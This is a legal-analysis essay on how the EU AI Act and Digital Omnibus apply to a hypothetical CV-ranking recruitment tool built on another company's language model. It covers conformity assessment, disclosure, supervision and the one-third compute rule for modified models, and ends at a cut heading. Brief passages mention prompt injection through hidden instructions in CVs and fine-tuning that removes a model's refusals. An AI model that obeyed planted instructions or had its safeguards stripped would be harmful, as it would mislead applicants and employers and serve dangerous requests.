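Before supplying the tool, the firm must complete a conformity assessment under Article 43. For recruitment tools, the firm does this itself through a procedure called internal control, which doesn't require anyone outside the firm to read the technical documentation. The firm verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, uses the technical documentation to check the tool against Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking that shows a product meets EU rules, and registers the tool in the EU database.

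The same procedure applies in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, so a provider can assess its own system for marking exams, scoring loan applicants or helping officials examine asylum claims. The Commission has the power to bring in notified bodies for these areas too, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus confirms that, for now, the only Annex III systems they assess are biometric ones.

Even for biometrics, providers can sometimes assess their own systems. According to SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), a provider that has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for the training data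 and test the system, and the provider needs its certificate before going to market. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority (the regulator that supervises AI systems) takes the notified body's place, and the Commission does so for some systems under the AI Office. Of the systems in Annex III, a biometric system for the police therefore comes closest to an aircraft design under FAA review.

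Products on the first route follow the assessment procedure in their own safety law, with the AI requirements added. Many will need a notified body, though the Digital Omnibus makes clear that a high-risk AI component does not by itself make one compulsory. If the product's safety law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, it can do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

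That condition could be hard to meet, because hardly any of the standards exist. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated that month. If the others are still missing when the duties start to apply, and the Commission has issued no common specifications, some manufacturers and all providers of biometric systems will need a notified body that they could otherwise have avoided. The recruitment firm will not need one, because its right to assess its own tool does not depend on any standard.

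### What the organisation using the system owes

Under Article 26, the supermarket chain must use the tool according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would be hard to defend relying on a recruiter who never reads past the tenth name on the tool's list. The chain must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Before using a high-risk system on its own staff, it must inform workers and their representatives. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority.

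The chain does not need anybody's permission to start using the tool. An airline has to convince the FAA that it can train its crews and maintain its fleet, but the chain never has to show a regulator that its recruiters can oversee the tool. If they can't, an authority may not find out until applicants have complained.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to do this before using the tool to hire nurses, but the supermarket chain would not. The hospital would describe how often it meant to use the tool, whom the tool could harm, who would oversee it and what would happen if something went wrong. It would then send the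 results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for an answer. Public authorities must also register their use of Annex III systems, and may not use one that its provider has not registered.

Article 5(3), by contrast, requires a court or an independent administrative authority to authorise each police use of live facial recognition and similar biometric identification systems in public places. In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the results. Article 26 is looser for searches of recorded footage for a suspect, which generally require authorisation in advance or within 48 hours.

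These are permissions, but they work more like a search warrant than an air carrier certificate. Under Article 5(3), the court decides whether one operation is necessary and proportionate and limits its duration, area and the people it may target, but does not certify that the police force is fit to run the technology.

### Model duties first, system duties later

Most of these system duties do not apply yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later. The Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, because the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, since the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

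The postponement covers classification, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not formally cover Article 43 on conformity assessment, but that article applies only to systems that Article 6 classifies as high-risk, so no assessment is required until Article 6 applies.

Lawmakers wrote the Act around systems and added models late, but the model duties are the ones the Commission can now enforce. It can fine the AI company for failing to document its language model. Until December 2027, the software firm can sell a tool that ranks parents too low, with no risk management, logs or conformity assessment, without breaching Articles 9 to 15. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to the tool, and a few of the Act's other rules on systems are already in force. The bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and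 since August 2026 chatbot users have had a right to know they are dealing with AI.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Supplying one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. The software firm could launch its tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without ever assessing it, though few software firms leave a product unchanged for long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

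### An assistant that nobody labelled for recruitment

Suppose the supermarket chain subscribes to a general-purpose assistant instead of buying the recruitment tool. The provider advertises the assistant for general office work and does not mention hiring. A manager uploads 200 CVs and asks for the best ten. The assistant is now performing the same task as the recruitment tool, but on a narrow reading of "intended purpose", its provider did not intend it for recruitment.

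The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose when the provider markets it for tasks of every kind without consistently ruling those uses out. The system is then classified as high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider cannot avoid the classification by forbidding recruitment uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. It has to describe the limits on use clearly and concretely in all its materials.

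The assistant's provider could then meet Articles 9 to 15 for every high-risk use it had not excluded, which might mean testing one product for hiring, marking exams and scoring loan applicants. Or it could properly exclude those uses. A customer that still used the assistant to rank applicants might then take on the provider's duties.

The law firm DLA Piper, which advises companies on the Act, warns that the draft "may set a high bar". Many providers market their assistants for a wide range of tasks, including human resources and public-sector decisions. The firm reads the draft as presuming that such products are high-risk unless the provider has clearly ruled those uses out.

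The Commission's position on disclaimers is stronger because Article 3(12) counts sales materials, as well as instructions, as evidence of a system's intended purpose. A provider whose website shows a recruiter using the system to rank applicants therefore cannot exclude that use from the intended purpose through a contract clause.

Its position on providers that don't mention a use is weaker. Article 3(12) refers to a use that the provider has specified, and a provider that never mentions hiring has arguably not specified it. The Commission could reply that an offer of help with any office task includes hiring, and that seems fair for a product sold in those words. But the draft also counts it against the provider if a use is feasible and foreseeable given the system's capabilities. Providers of more broadly capable systems therefore have to exclude more uses by name, and the classification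 starts to depend on capability when it is supposed to depend on purpose.

The Commission had not adopted final guidelines by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500. The consultation closed in July, and Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. That version will not be binding either. If a provider disputes the rule on silence, the Court of Justice will have to decide whether Article 3(12) supports the rule.

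## What connects the model's maker, the system's maker and their supervisors

The software firm is responsible for the whole recruitment tool, including a language model it did not train and may not be able to inspect. Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires the AI company to give information to firms that build on its model. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on what else the software firm needs. If a national authority investigating the tool cannot get information about the model, it can request the information through the AI Office under Article 75(3).

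### What the AI company must disclose

The AI company must prepare its information for any firm that intends to build the model into a system, and must keep it up to date. Under the text of Article 53 published by the European Commission, the information must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties. It must also contain, as a minimum, the eleven items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Eight of them make up a general description of the model:

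- the tasks it is meant to perform and the types of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policies;
- the release date and methods of distribution;
- how it interacts with outside hardware or software;
- the versions of relevant software;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the modality (such as text or images) and format of its inputs and outputs;
- its licence.

The other three concern integration and development:

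- the technical means of building the model into a system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools;
- the modality and format of inputs and outputs again, this time with their maximum size;
- the data used for training, testing and validation, including their type, where they came from and how the AI company curated them.

Some of these items could rule out the model. If the acceptable use policy forbids hiring decisions, the firm needs another supplier. The maximum input size determines whether the tool can compare a long CV with a long job description at once. The number of parameters is almost no help in judging how well the model ranks drivers.

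Annex XII does not mention test results, error rates or known biases. The AI company will have some of these, because it must record its evaluations in the technical documentation it keeps for the AI Office, but the annex does not require it to pass them on to system builders. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe the annex as a strict subset of what the AI Office can obtain. They think builders would need the fuller documentation to work out how to comply.

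The software firm can argue that it is entitled to more information, because Annex XII is only a minimum and the information must enable the firm to meet its own duties. If the firm cannot judge the tool's accuracy in Polish without knowing how the model performed in Polish, the AI company arguably has to tell it. The AI company can reply that Article 53(1)(b) also protects its trade secrets, and the Act does not explain how to balance that protection against the firm's need for information. The firm's argument is good for results that the AI company can summarise without revealing how it trained the model, such as error rates by language, but weaker for the training methods themselves. The Commission could settle part of the question by amending Annex XII, which the Act allows it to do as technology develops.

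The code of practice adds a Model Documentation Form, which covers known limitations and integration requirements. But Punzi and colleagues find that the form largely follows the Act's annexes.

A firm that gets too little information from a model provider can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July, takes complaints that a model provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The firm must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give reasons for its complaint, with supporting documents if possible. The Commission keeps complaints confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. It promises to examine them but sets no deadline. A small firm whose only product runs on one supplier's model may well prefer to ask that supplier again rather than complain.

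### An agreement in writing

Article 25(4) goes further than Annex XII. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies part of it to make a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act. The text as amended in 2026 lists AI models among the things a third party may supply. The software firm could therefore ask for early access to a new version of the model, a warning before the old one is withdrawn, or help in tracing the cause of a strange ranking.

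The agreement required by Article 25(4) must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the two companies must decide between themselves what that means. Punzi and colleagues point out that model providers hold the know-how, the training and evaluation resources, and the bargaining power. A small software firm may receive only the AI company's standard terms and a link to its documentation. If these don't meet the article's requirements, the firm may be in breach too, because the duty applies to both companies.

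The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts, but it had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote in November 2026. They mention two substitutes: clauses drafted with the Commission's support for public bodies that buy AI, and sample clauses from the Society for Computers and Law.

Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but, oddly, does not mention the written agreement in paragraph 4. The European Commission's non-binding summary of the article assumes that secrets are protected throughout, and an AI company can refuse to sign terms that would expose them. It would therefore be bold for a software firm to conclude that the AI company cannot rely on secrecy under paragraph 4, although it can under Article 53.

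Articles 53 and 25(4) treat open-source models differently. The open-source exemption in Article 53 covers the Annex XII information. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. So a provider that has no duty to document its model for the software firm may still have to make a written agreement with the firm.

It is hard to see how that would work when anyone can download the model and the provider may never learn that the firm exists. An open-source licence is a written agreement of sorts, but the software usually comes as is, with no promise of help. The firm may not lose much, because it can run tests on a downloaded model that it could not run through an API, such as analysing how much each detail of a CV contributes to the score.

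The Article 25 requirement for a written agreement also comes late, because the Digital Omnibus postponed that part of the Act (Council of the EU, 2026, recitals). For recruitment tools, it applies from 2 December 2027, more than two years after the duty to supply the Annex XII information. Until then, the firm can get more than Article 53(1)(b) gives it only if the AI company agrees.

### Thirty days for the authority

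Suppose a rejected applicant complains in 2028, and a national market surveillance authority investigates the tool. The software firm can show from its records that the tool ranks parents returning from leave low, but not whether the model or the firm's instructions are the cause. The AI company will not share its bias tests.

Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the authority can then send the AI Office a reasoned request, but only if it has made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information about the model and cannot finish its investigation without it. The AI Office enforces access and must supply what it considers relevant to the tool's compliance without delay, and within 30 days.

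This way, the authority could obtain the AI company's evaluation results, which Annex XII leaves out. But the AI Office decides what is relevant, even though the national authority knows the case better. Thirty days may also be tight if the AI Office does not yet have the documents, since model providers only have to hand over their technical documentation on request. The software firm gets no help building the tool, because the information goes to the authority, which must keep it confidential.

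### What the software firm has to test itself

Punzi and colleagues, Italian researchers and bank staff, examined in detail what the builder of a recruitment system has to prove. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on technical documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions. Their hypothetical system uses another company's language model, without further training, to read CVs and job descriptions, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They have yet to test the resulting toolkit with builders of real systems.

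The table below sets out the same kind of exercise for the software firm's tool.

| What the firm must show | What the Annex XII information offers | What the firm must test or record itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** the tool ranks applicants well enough for its purpose | Intended tasks, input formats and size limits | Rankings checked against expert judgement, by type of job, language and group of applicants |
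| **Robustness:** rankings stay consistent despite errors, faults and attacks | Software versions and integration instructions | Reworded and reformatted CVs, hidden instructions, API outages, new versions of the model |
| **Data:** the firm's data are relevant, representative and checked for bias | Type, origin and curation of the model's training data | Source of the test CVs, choice of labels, and the effect of details such as a career break |

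To investigate the low ranking of parents, the firm could use what Punzi and colleagues call an ablation test, which removes one detail from a CV to see how the score changes. The firm would delete only the career break from a few hundred real CVs and compare the scores. If the scores rise, the tool penalises the break. The firm could then repeat the test with different instructions to find out whether the fault lies in the original instructions or in the model.

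Comparing shortlisting rates takes far more data. Suppose the firm keeps its limit of a two-percentage-point gap between men and women, and the tool shortlists about one applicant in five. To measure the gap to within one point either way, with 95 per cent confidence, the firm needs 1.96² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.01², or about 12,300 CVs from each group. The AI company's bias tests cannot replace this work, because the company has not seen the firm's instructions, scoring code or applicants.

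The firm may have to do it more than once, because the scores can shift when the AI company updates the model behind the API, even if the firm has changed nothing. Punzi and colleagues therefore suggest that builders track model versions, have a fallback, and watch for unusual patterns in the output.

The firm's task on data is narrower than a reader of Article 10 might expect. Punzi and colleagues ask about the data the builder uses for testing, because their system involves no training. Under that approach, the firm doesn't have to audit the vast body of text the AI company used to train the model. It still has to look for the effects of that text in the rankings, and knowing the type and origin of the training data gives it only a rough idea of where to look.

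Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, is more optimistic about this division of work. He argues that the model provider trains a robust model and discloses its known accuracy limits, the system builder validates it for the application, and the deployer monitors performance, so each company does what it controls and is best able to do. This is sensible in principle, but Annex XII does not list accuracy limits. Teichmann also compares the documentation to a model card, a standard summary of a model that includes its performance for different groups of people, but the annex does not require that either. Punzi and colleagues' view that the builder may lack the evidence it needs fits the text better.

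The shortage also affects applicants, who have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The supermarket chain must give that explanation, but it knows only what the software firm has told it, and the software firm knows only what it has tested or learned from the AI company.

A tool is not presumed to comply with the Act just because its model complies fully. Harmonised standards will create a presumption of compliance under Article 53(4), but it will cover only the AI company's own duties. Codes of practice create no such presumption, according to the Council of the EU's text. The software firm can include the AI company's documents in its file as evidence, but an authority can disagree with any of them. The AI Office makes no findings about a model that the firm could rely on in the way a power company can rely on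 the NRC's findings about a certified reactor.

### What builders actually receive

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched public repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, for mentions of the AI Act. The search ran up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. It covered about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), a million discussions and more than 70 million records of changes. Two people independently labelled the 3,332 matches and agreed on 96 per cent of them. More than half of the matches were irrelevant or not in English, often because "AIA" is also the code for the Arosi language.

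That left just over 1,500 genuine mentions of the Act. Those on the cards were mostly claims that the repository complied or that somebody, often the user, was responsible for compliance. They rarely included an explanation of how anyone had complied. Some were claims that the Act did not apply because the model was not general-purpose.

The study measures how often publishers refer to the law, which is a poor guide to how much a builder can learn from them. A model card can contain all the information listed in Annex XII without naming the Act, and many of the people who publish on Hugging Face are exempt from supplying that information.

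Studies of what the cards contain are more informative, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise several. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems and found that the cards usually included technical details but largely omitted information on safety and interpretability. Kapitsaki examined 11,682 cards for popular datasets and found that 3.47 per cent described the source data and 6.81 per cent had a section on bias and limitations. An earlier study of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues found that publishers rarely filled in the section on limitations.

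The pattern fits the complaint of Punzi and colleagues, since the cards lack what the software firm would most want to know. But all these studies concern an open platform, where a volunteer may publish a model in an afternoon. The AI company in the recruitment example sells access to its model, has paying customers and faces fines, so it may well give the software firm more information, though the studies do not show whether it does.

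### Who supervises the tool

Supervision only partly follows the split between model and system. The Commission alone enforces the duties on models, through the AI Office. Who enforces the duties on a system now depends on who built it.

Article 75 as adopted in 2024 gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. Those powers were not explicitly exclusive, and national authorities were to supervise systems in general. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems and widened the group of systems covered. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

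The amended article covers a system if its provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the model. It also covers any system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The first group has exceptions, which leave these systems with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
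- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

For the recruitment tool, the AI Office therefore supervises the AI company's model, and a national authority supervises the software firm. If the AI company launched a rival tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the rival tool too. If the AI company bought the software firm, the AI Office would also take over supervision of the original tool, even if the code stayed the same. If the software firm sold its tool to a job-search site that counts as a very large online platform, the AI Office would become responsible for the tool in that setting, regardless of who trained the model.

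The supermarket chain stays under its national authority in nearly all of these cases. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. An investigation into unfair rankings by the AI company's own tool could therefore need the AI Office to examine the design and a national authority to examine the recruiters.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises may ask the Office to investigate. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions at issue. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. It must also notify a country's authority before banning a system from that country's market or withdrawing the system from it.

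An older paragraph, Article 75(2), still requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office on general-purpose systems that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as the office assistant from the previous section. If the assistant's provider also made the model, the AI Office alone now supervises the assistant, so the paragraph matters mainly for assistants that run on another company's model.

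The AI Office can do more than ask for documents about a system. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, it can order a company to give access to its system, explain it and preserve data. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs them. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether the investigation is necessary. For a company whose engineers and servers are in California, the power to order access will probably matter more than the power to enter its EU offices.

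### Assessment before sale

Article 75(1e), new in 2026, makes the AI Office responsible for the third-party conformity assessment that some high-risk systems under its supervision need before they reach the market. The Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and at the provider's expense, and it can withdraw the task from a body that performs badly.

This is the closest the AI Office comes to approving anything in advance, but it applies to very few systems. Most AI in regulated products is outside the AI Office's competence, and among the Annex III uses, only some biometric systems need a notified body. That leaves mainly biometric systems whose provider also made the model, or that run on a very large platform, in cases where the standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them. The AI company could sell its own recruitment tool after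 an internal check, as the software firm can, and the AI Office would not be involved.

### The case for one supervisor

The recitals in the Council of the EU's text justify the change mainly as a way to keep supervision coherent. The Commission already has exclusive competence over models, and some of the systems built on them reach a great many people. It also enforces the Digital Services Act for large platforms, so the same service would otherwise face two sets of supervisors for related risks. The change has a practical benefit too, because the AI Office can demand the model's documentation directly when it investigates the AI company's own recruitment tool, without anyone having to exhaust "all appropriate efforts" or wait 30 days.

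Teichmann also draws on data protection law to explain why the Commission enforces the duties on models, whose providers are few and often based outside the EU. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases. Citing the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, he writes that in practice Ireland's authority determined the pace of enforcement for all of Europe. The argument applies nearly as well to systems that those same companies build.

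But an overstretched office can delay cases in Brussels as much as in Dublin, and no national authority may step in while the AI Office is deciding. Under the recitals, the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent, expert staff, but this is without prejudice to the EU's budget procedure, so the money is not guaranteed. Article 75a lets the AI Office recover its costs from companies in cases of non-compliance, but it has to find the investigators first. Its small staff now has to supervise the most capable models and many of the most widely used systems.

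The dividing line is also crude, because it depends on who owns the model, which has little to do with how much harm a recruitment tool can cause or how well a supervisor understands hiring. A national authority is more likely to know its country's employment law and to hear from applicants there. Two tools that do the same job for the same employers can now have different supervisors, who may disagree about what Article 15 means by appropriate accuracy. Teichmann notes that the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, has weaker powers to resolve such disagreements than its data protection counterpart, which can issue binding decisions.

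Centralising supervision makes sense where the problem lies in the model, because the AI Office can examine both the model and the system, but less so where the problem is how employers use the tool. The amended article partly allows for this by leaving national authorities to supervise most deployers, although the authority that finds the fault may then have to ask the AI Office to act against the provider.

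## When a change makes someone else the responsible provider

The AI company is the provider of its language model and the software firm is the provider of the recruitment tool, but both products can change. The software firm might train the model further on old job applications, or the supermarket chain might start using the tool to decide promotions. Whoever makes such a change may take over as provider, and the test is different for models and systems. For models, the European Commission mainly considers how much computing went into the change. For systems, the test under Article 25 of the Act depends on whose name is on the product, whether it still meets the requirements, and what it is for.

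### One third of the original compute

The Act does not specify when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. A recital mentions only that people may modify or fine-tune such models into new ones (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data). Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anyone other than the original provider who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change.

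For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is therefore 10^25 FLOP. An ordinary fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP uses one ten-thousandth of that. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. If the model has 300 billion parameters, the AI company therefore trained it on about 17 trillion tokens, and the fine-tune covers about 560 million. At 2,000 tokens per job application, the software firm could train the model on nearly 280,000 applications with that fine-tune. To reach the threshold, it would need about 5.6 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount.

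The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger. Under a fixed threshold, someone adapting a large model would exceed it with less data than someone adapting a small one.

A modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, since Annex XII does not list training compute among the things the AI company must tell builders. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the guidelines replace the usual line, a third of the original compute, with a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The substitute can be far stricter than the usual line. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the presumption of systemic risk, the usual line is 3 × 10^24, or ninety times the substitute. A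 firm planning a large modification therefore has good reason to ask the AI company for the original figure.

For a model without systemic risk, the modifier counts only the operations that directly update the parameters. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must also count other computing that improves the model's capabilities, such as generating private training data, including discarded samples, but can leave out evaluations. Adding new instructions or connecting the model to outside tools involves no training, so it adds nothing to the count, even if it greatly changes what the product can do.

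It is sometimes unclear who modified a model. An AI company may let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the parameters. Under the guidelines, control of the parameters may be an important factor, so a fine-tune that a customer orders through the API could count as the AI company's own modification.

### What the modifier owes, and what the developer's own updates change

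A modifier that becomes a provider need only cover the modification in its technical documentation and its information for builders, and only the data it used in its copyright policy and training summary. A firm that modifies a model purely for internal use will often have no provider duties, but Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that this exemption applies only if the model has no systemic risk and the internal process is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A supermarket chain that heavily retrained a model to rank its job applicants would probably fail the last condition.

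If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the extra duties in Article 55. The guidelines limit the modifier's documentation duties but do not state a similar limit for these extra duties, and a modification would be hard to test separately from the original model.

A modification can also take a model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the compute used to train the original model counts towards the total. If a firm adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the firm becomes the provider because it added more than a third of the original compute. If it adds only 2.5 × 10^24, the total is still above the threshold, but the addition is less than a third. On the one-third indicator alone, nobody would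 then owe the extra duties for a model that the Act presumes to be among the most capable. The Commission's general test works better here, since crossing the threshold looks like a significant change in systemic risk.

When an AI company updates its own model, the result counts as the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text explicitly applies the compute threshold only to modifications by others. If the AI company uses another 10^25 FLOP on its model, it has updated an existing model, but an outside firm that uses slightly more than that becomes a provider.

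The Commission's reason is that it is difficult to tell where one of a developer's models ends and the next begins. The rule also makes sense because the one-third test is about who is responsible, and that does not change when a developer updates its own model. The developer's duties last throughout the model's lifecycle, so they all still apply after an update.

### Three ways to take over a system

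Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- it puts its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- it makes a substantial modification to the system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

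If the supermarket chain offered the recruitment tool to its franchisees under its own brand, it could become the provider even without changing the code.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Schnurr, whose project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among others, applies this definition to a case similar to the recruitment tool. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos from candidates. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, they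 are likely to be substantial, which would make the retailer the provider.

Schnurr finds other changes harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for every job it advertises, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist using the vendor's own settings. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version that ranks applicants quite differently. In that last case the vendor remains the provider, but it must carry out a new conformity assessment if the change is substantial. A model developer's update to its own model never triggers a new assessment.

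Whether a change makes the deployer a provider depends largely on what the vendor's initial assessment covered. If the vendor assessed its tool with shortlists of between 5 and 30 per cent of applicants, the supermarket chain can move the cut-off within that range and remain a deployer. If the vendor assessed only one setting, moving the cut-off might make the chain a provider. Schnurr calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice for the vendor, because a broader one costs more but leaves fewer changes to reassess later. Under a similar rule in Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

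When a modified product needs a new assessment, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, according to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law.

The definition works less well when changes accumulate or when systems depend on one another. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to score patients' surgical risk, and a separate system on the ward adjusts how readily it raises an alarm based on those scores. The supplier recalibrates the scoring system under a plan declared in advance, so the update probably does not count as substantial. The alarm system may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse, although nobody has changed it. Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing the combined effect of small updates, but acknowledges that this would mean more work for providers.

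### What the first provider hands over

When someone else takes over as provider under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. Article 25(2) then requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one. Under a list that the Digital Omnibus added in 2026, included in the European Commission's consolidated text, the original provider must, where relevant, supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. This is more than the software firm can explicitly demand from the AI company under Annex XII, which does not mention failure modes.

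The original provider can avoid the duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That exception suits the provider of a general office assistant, but it hardly fits the software firm, because its recruitment tool is already high-risk. So if the chain substantially modified the tool, the firm would probably have to help.

Schnurr lists several questions that Article 25(2) leaves open. It does not specify where the provider's statement ruling out high-risk uses has to appear, or whether the provider must support it with technical safeguards. The separate duty in Article 25(4) to agree terms with suppliers has no matching exception, so a provider that has ruled out high-risk uses might still owe some help if its system becomes a component of a high-risk one. The Act also does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider what it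 has done, so a company with thousands of API customers may never find out that one of them has replaced it as the responsible provider.

### A cheap change that removes safeguards

Suppose somebody downloads an open-source model with systemic risk, trains it briefly so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and publishes the result. Researchers have shown that a small amount of further training can weaken a model's refusals. That training would use far less than a third of the original model's training compute, so under the Commission's indicator that person would not be a provider and would have no duties under the model rules.

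The main weakness of the one-third rule is that the compute used for a change doesn't measure how much danger the change adds. A small amount of compute can be enough to make a model much more dangerous. A firm could also use an enormous amount to improve a model's Finnish, which would probably add little danger.

The system-level rule in Article 25(1) does not apply either if the person offers the altered model as a general chatbot and clearly rules out high-risk uses, because it has not become a high-risk system. A narrower rule may apply in some cases. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and providers must comply by 2 December 2026. The ban also covers placing a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such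 images, and it does not depend on compute.

Removing a safeguard matters much more inside a high-risk system. Schnurr includes replacing guardrails, reconfiguring filters and altering safety thresholds among the changes that can affect a system's compliance. If the supermarket chain switched off the recruitment tool's protection against hidden instructions in CVs, it could well become the tool's provider, even though the change would use no training compute.

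In its published answers, the European Commission explains that it set the threshold for models high because it wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* noted that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. A compute threshold is also easier for a small firm to check than a test of changed risk, which might require the firm to evaluate the model before knowing whether it had to. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may meet the criterion now, but describe it as primarily forward-looking because modifiers may use more compute in future.

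The guidelines make those who carry out large modifications responsible for systemic risk, on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee their effects. This implies that the original provider can be expected to foresee smaller modifications, including attempts to remove safeguards, and so could be held responsible for them. That is reasonable if the provider controls access through an API and can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job. The provider of an open-source model has to consider the risk before release, because it cannot stop anyone from modifying the model afterwards.

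The high threshold for modifications is therefore right for documentation and copyright, where it spares thousands of firms paperwork of little use to anyone, but it is much harder to defend for systemic risk. The Commission could improve it without new legislation, because compute is only an indicator and the underlying test already includes a significant change in systemic risk. The guidelines explicitly allow exceptions below the compute threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose, but not below the one for modifications. In its published answers, the Commission treats the one-third figure as if it were the whole test. An explicit exception for modifications would at least cover companies that sell altered models openly, though someone who publishes one anonymously is unlikely to notify the Commission.

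### An employer that ranks applicants with a general assistant

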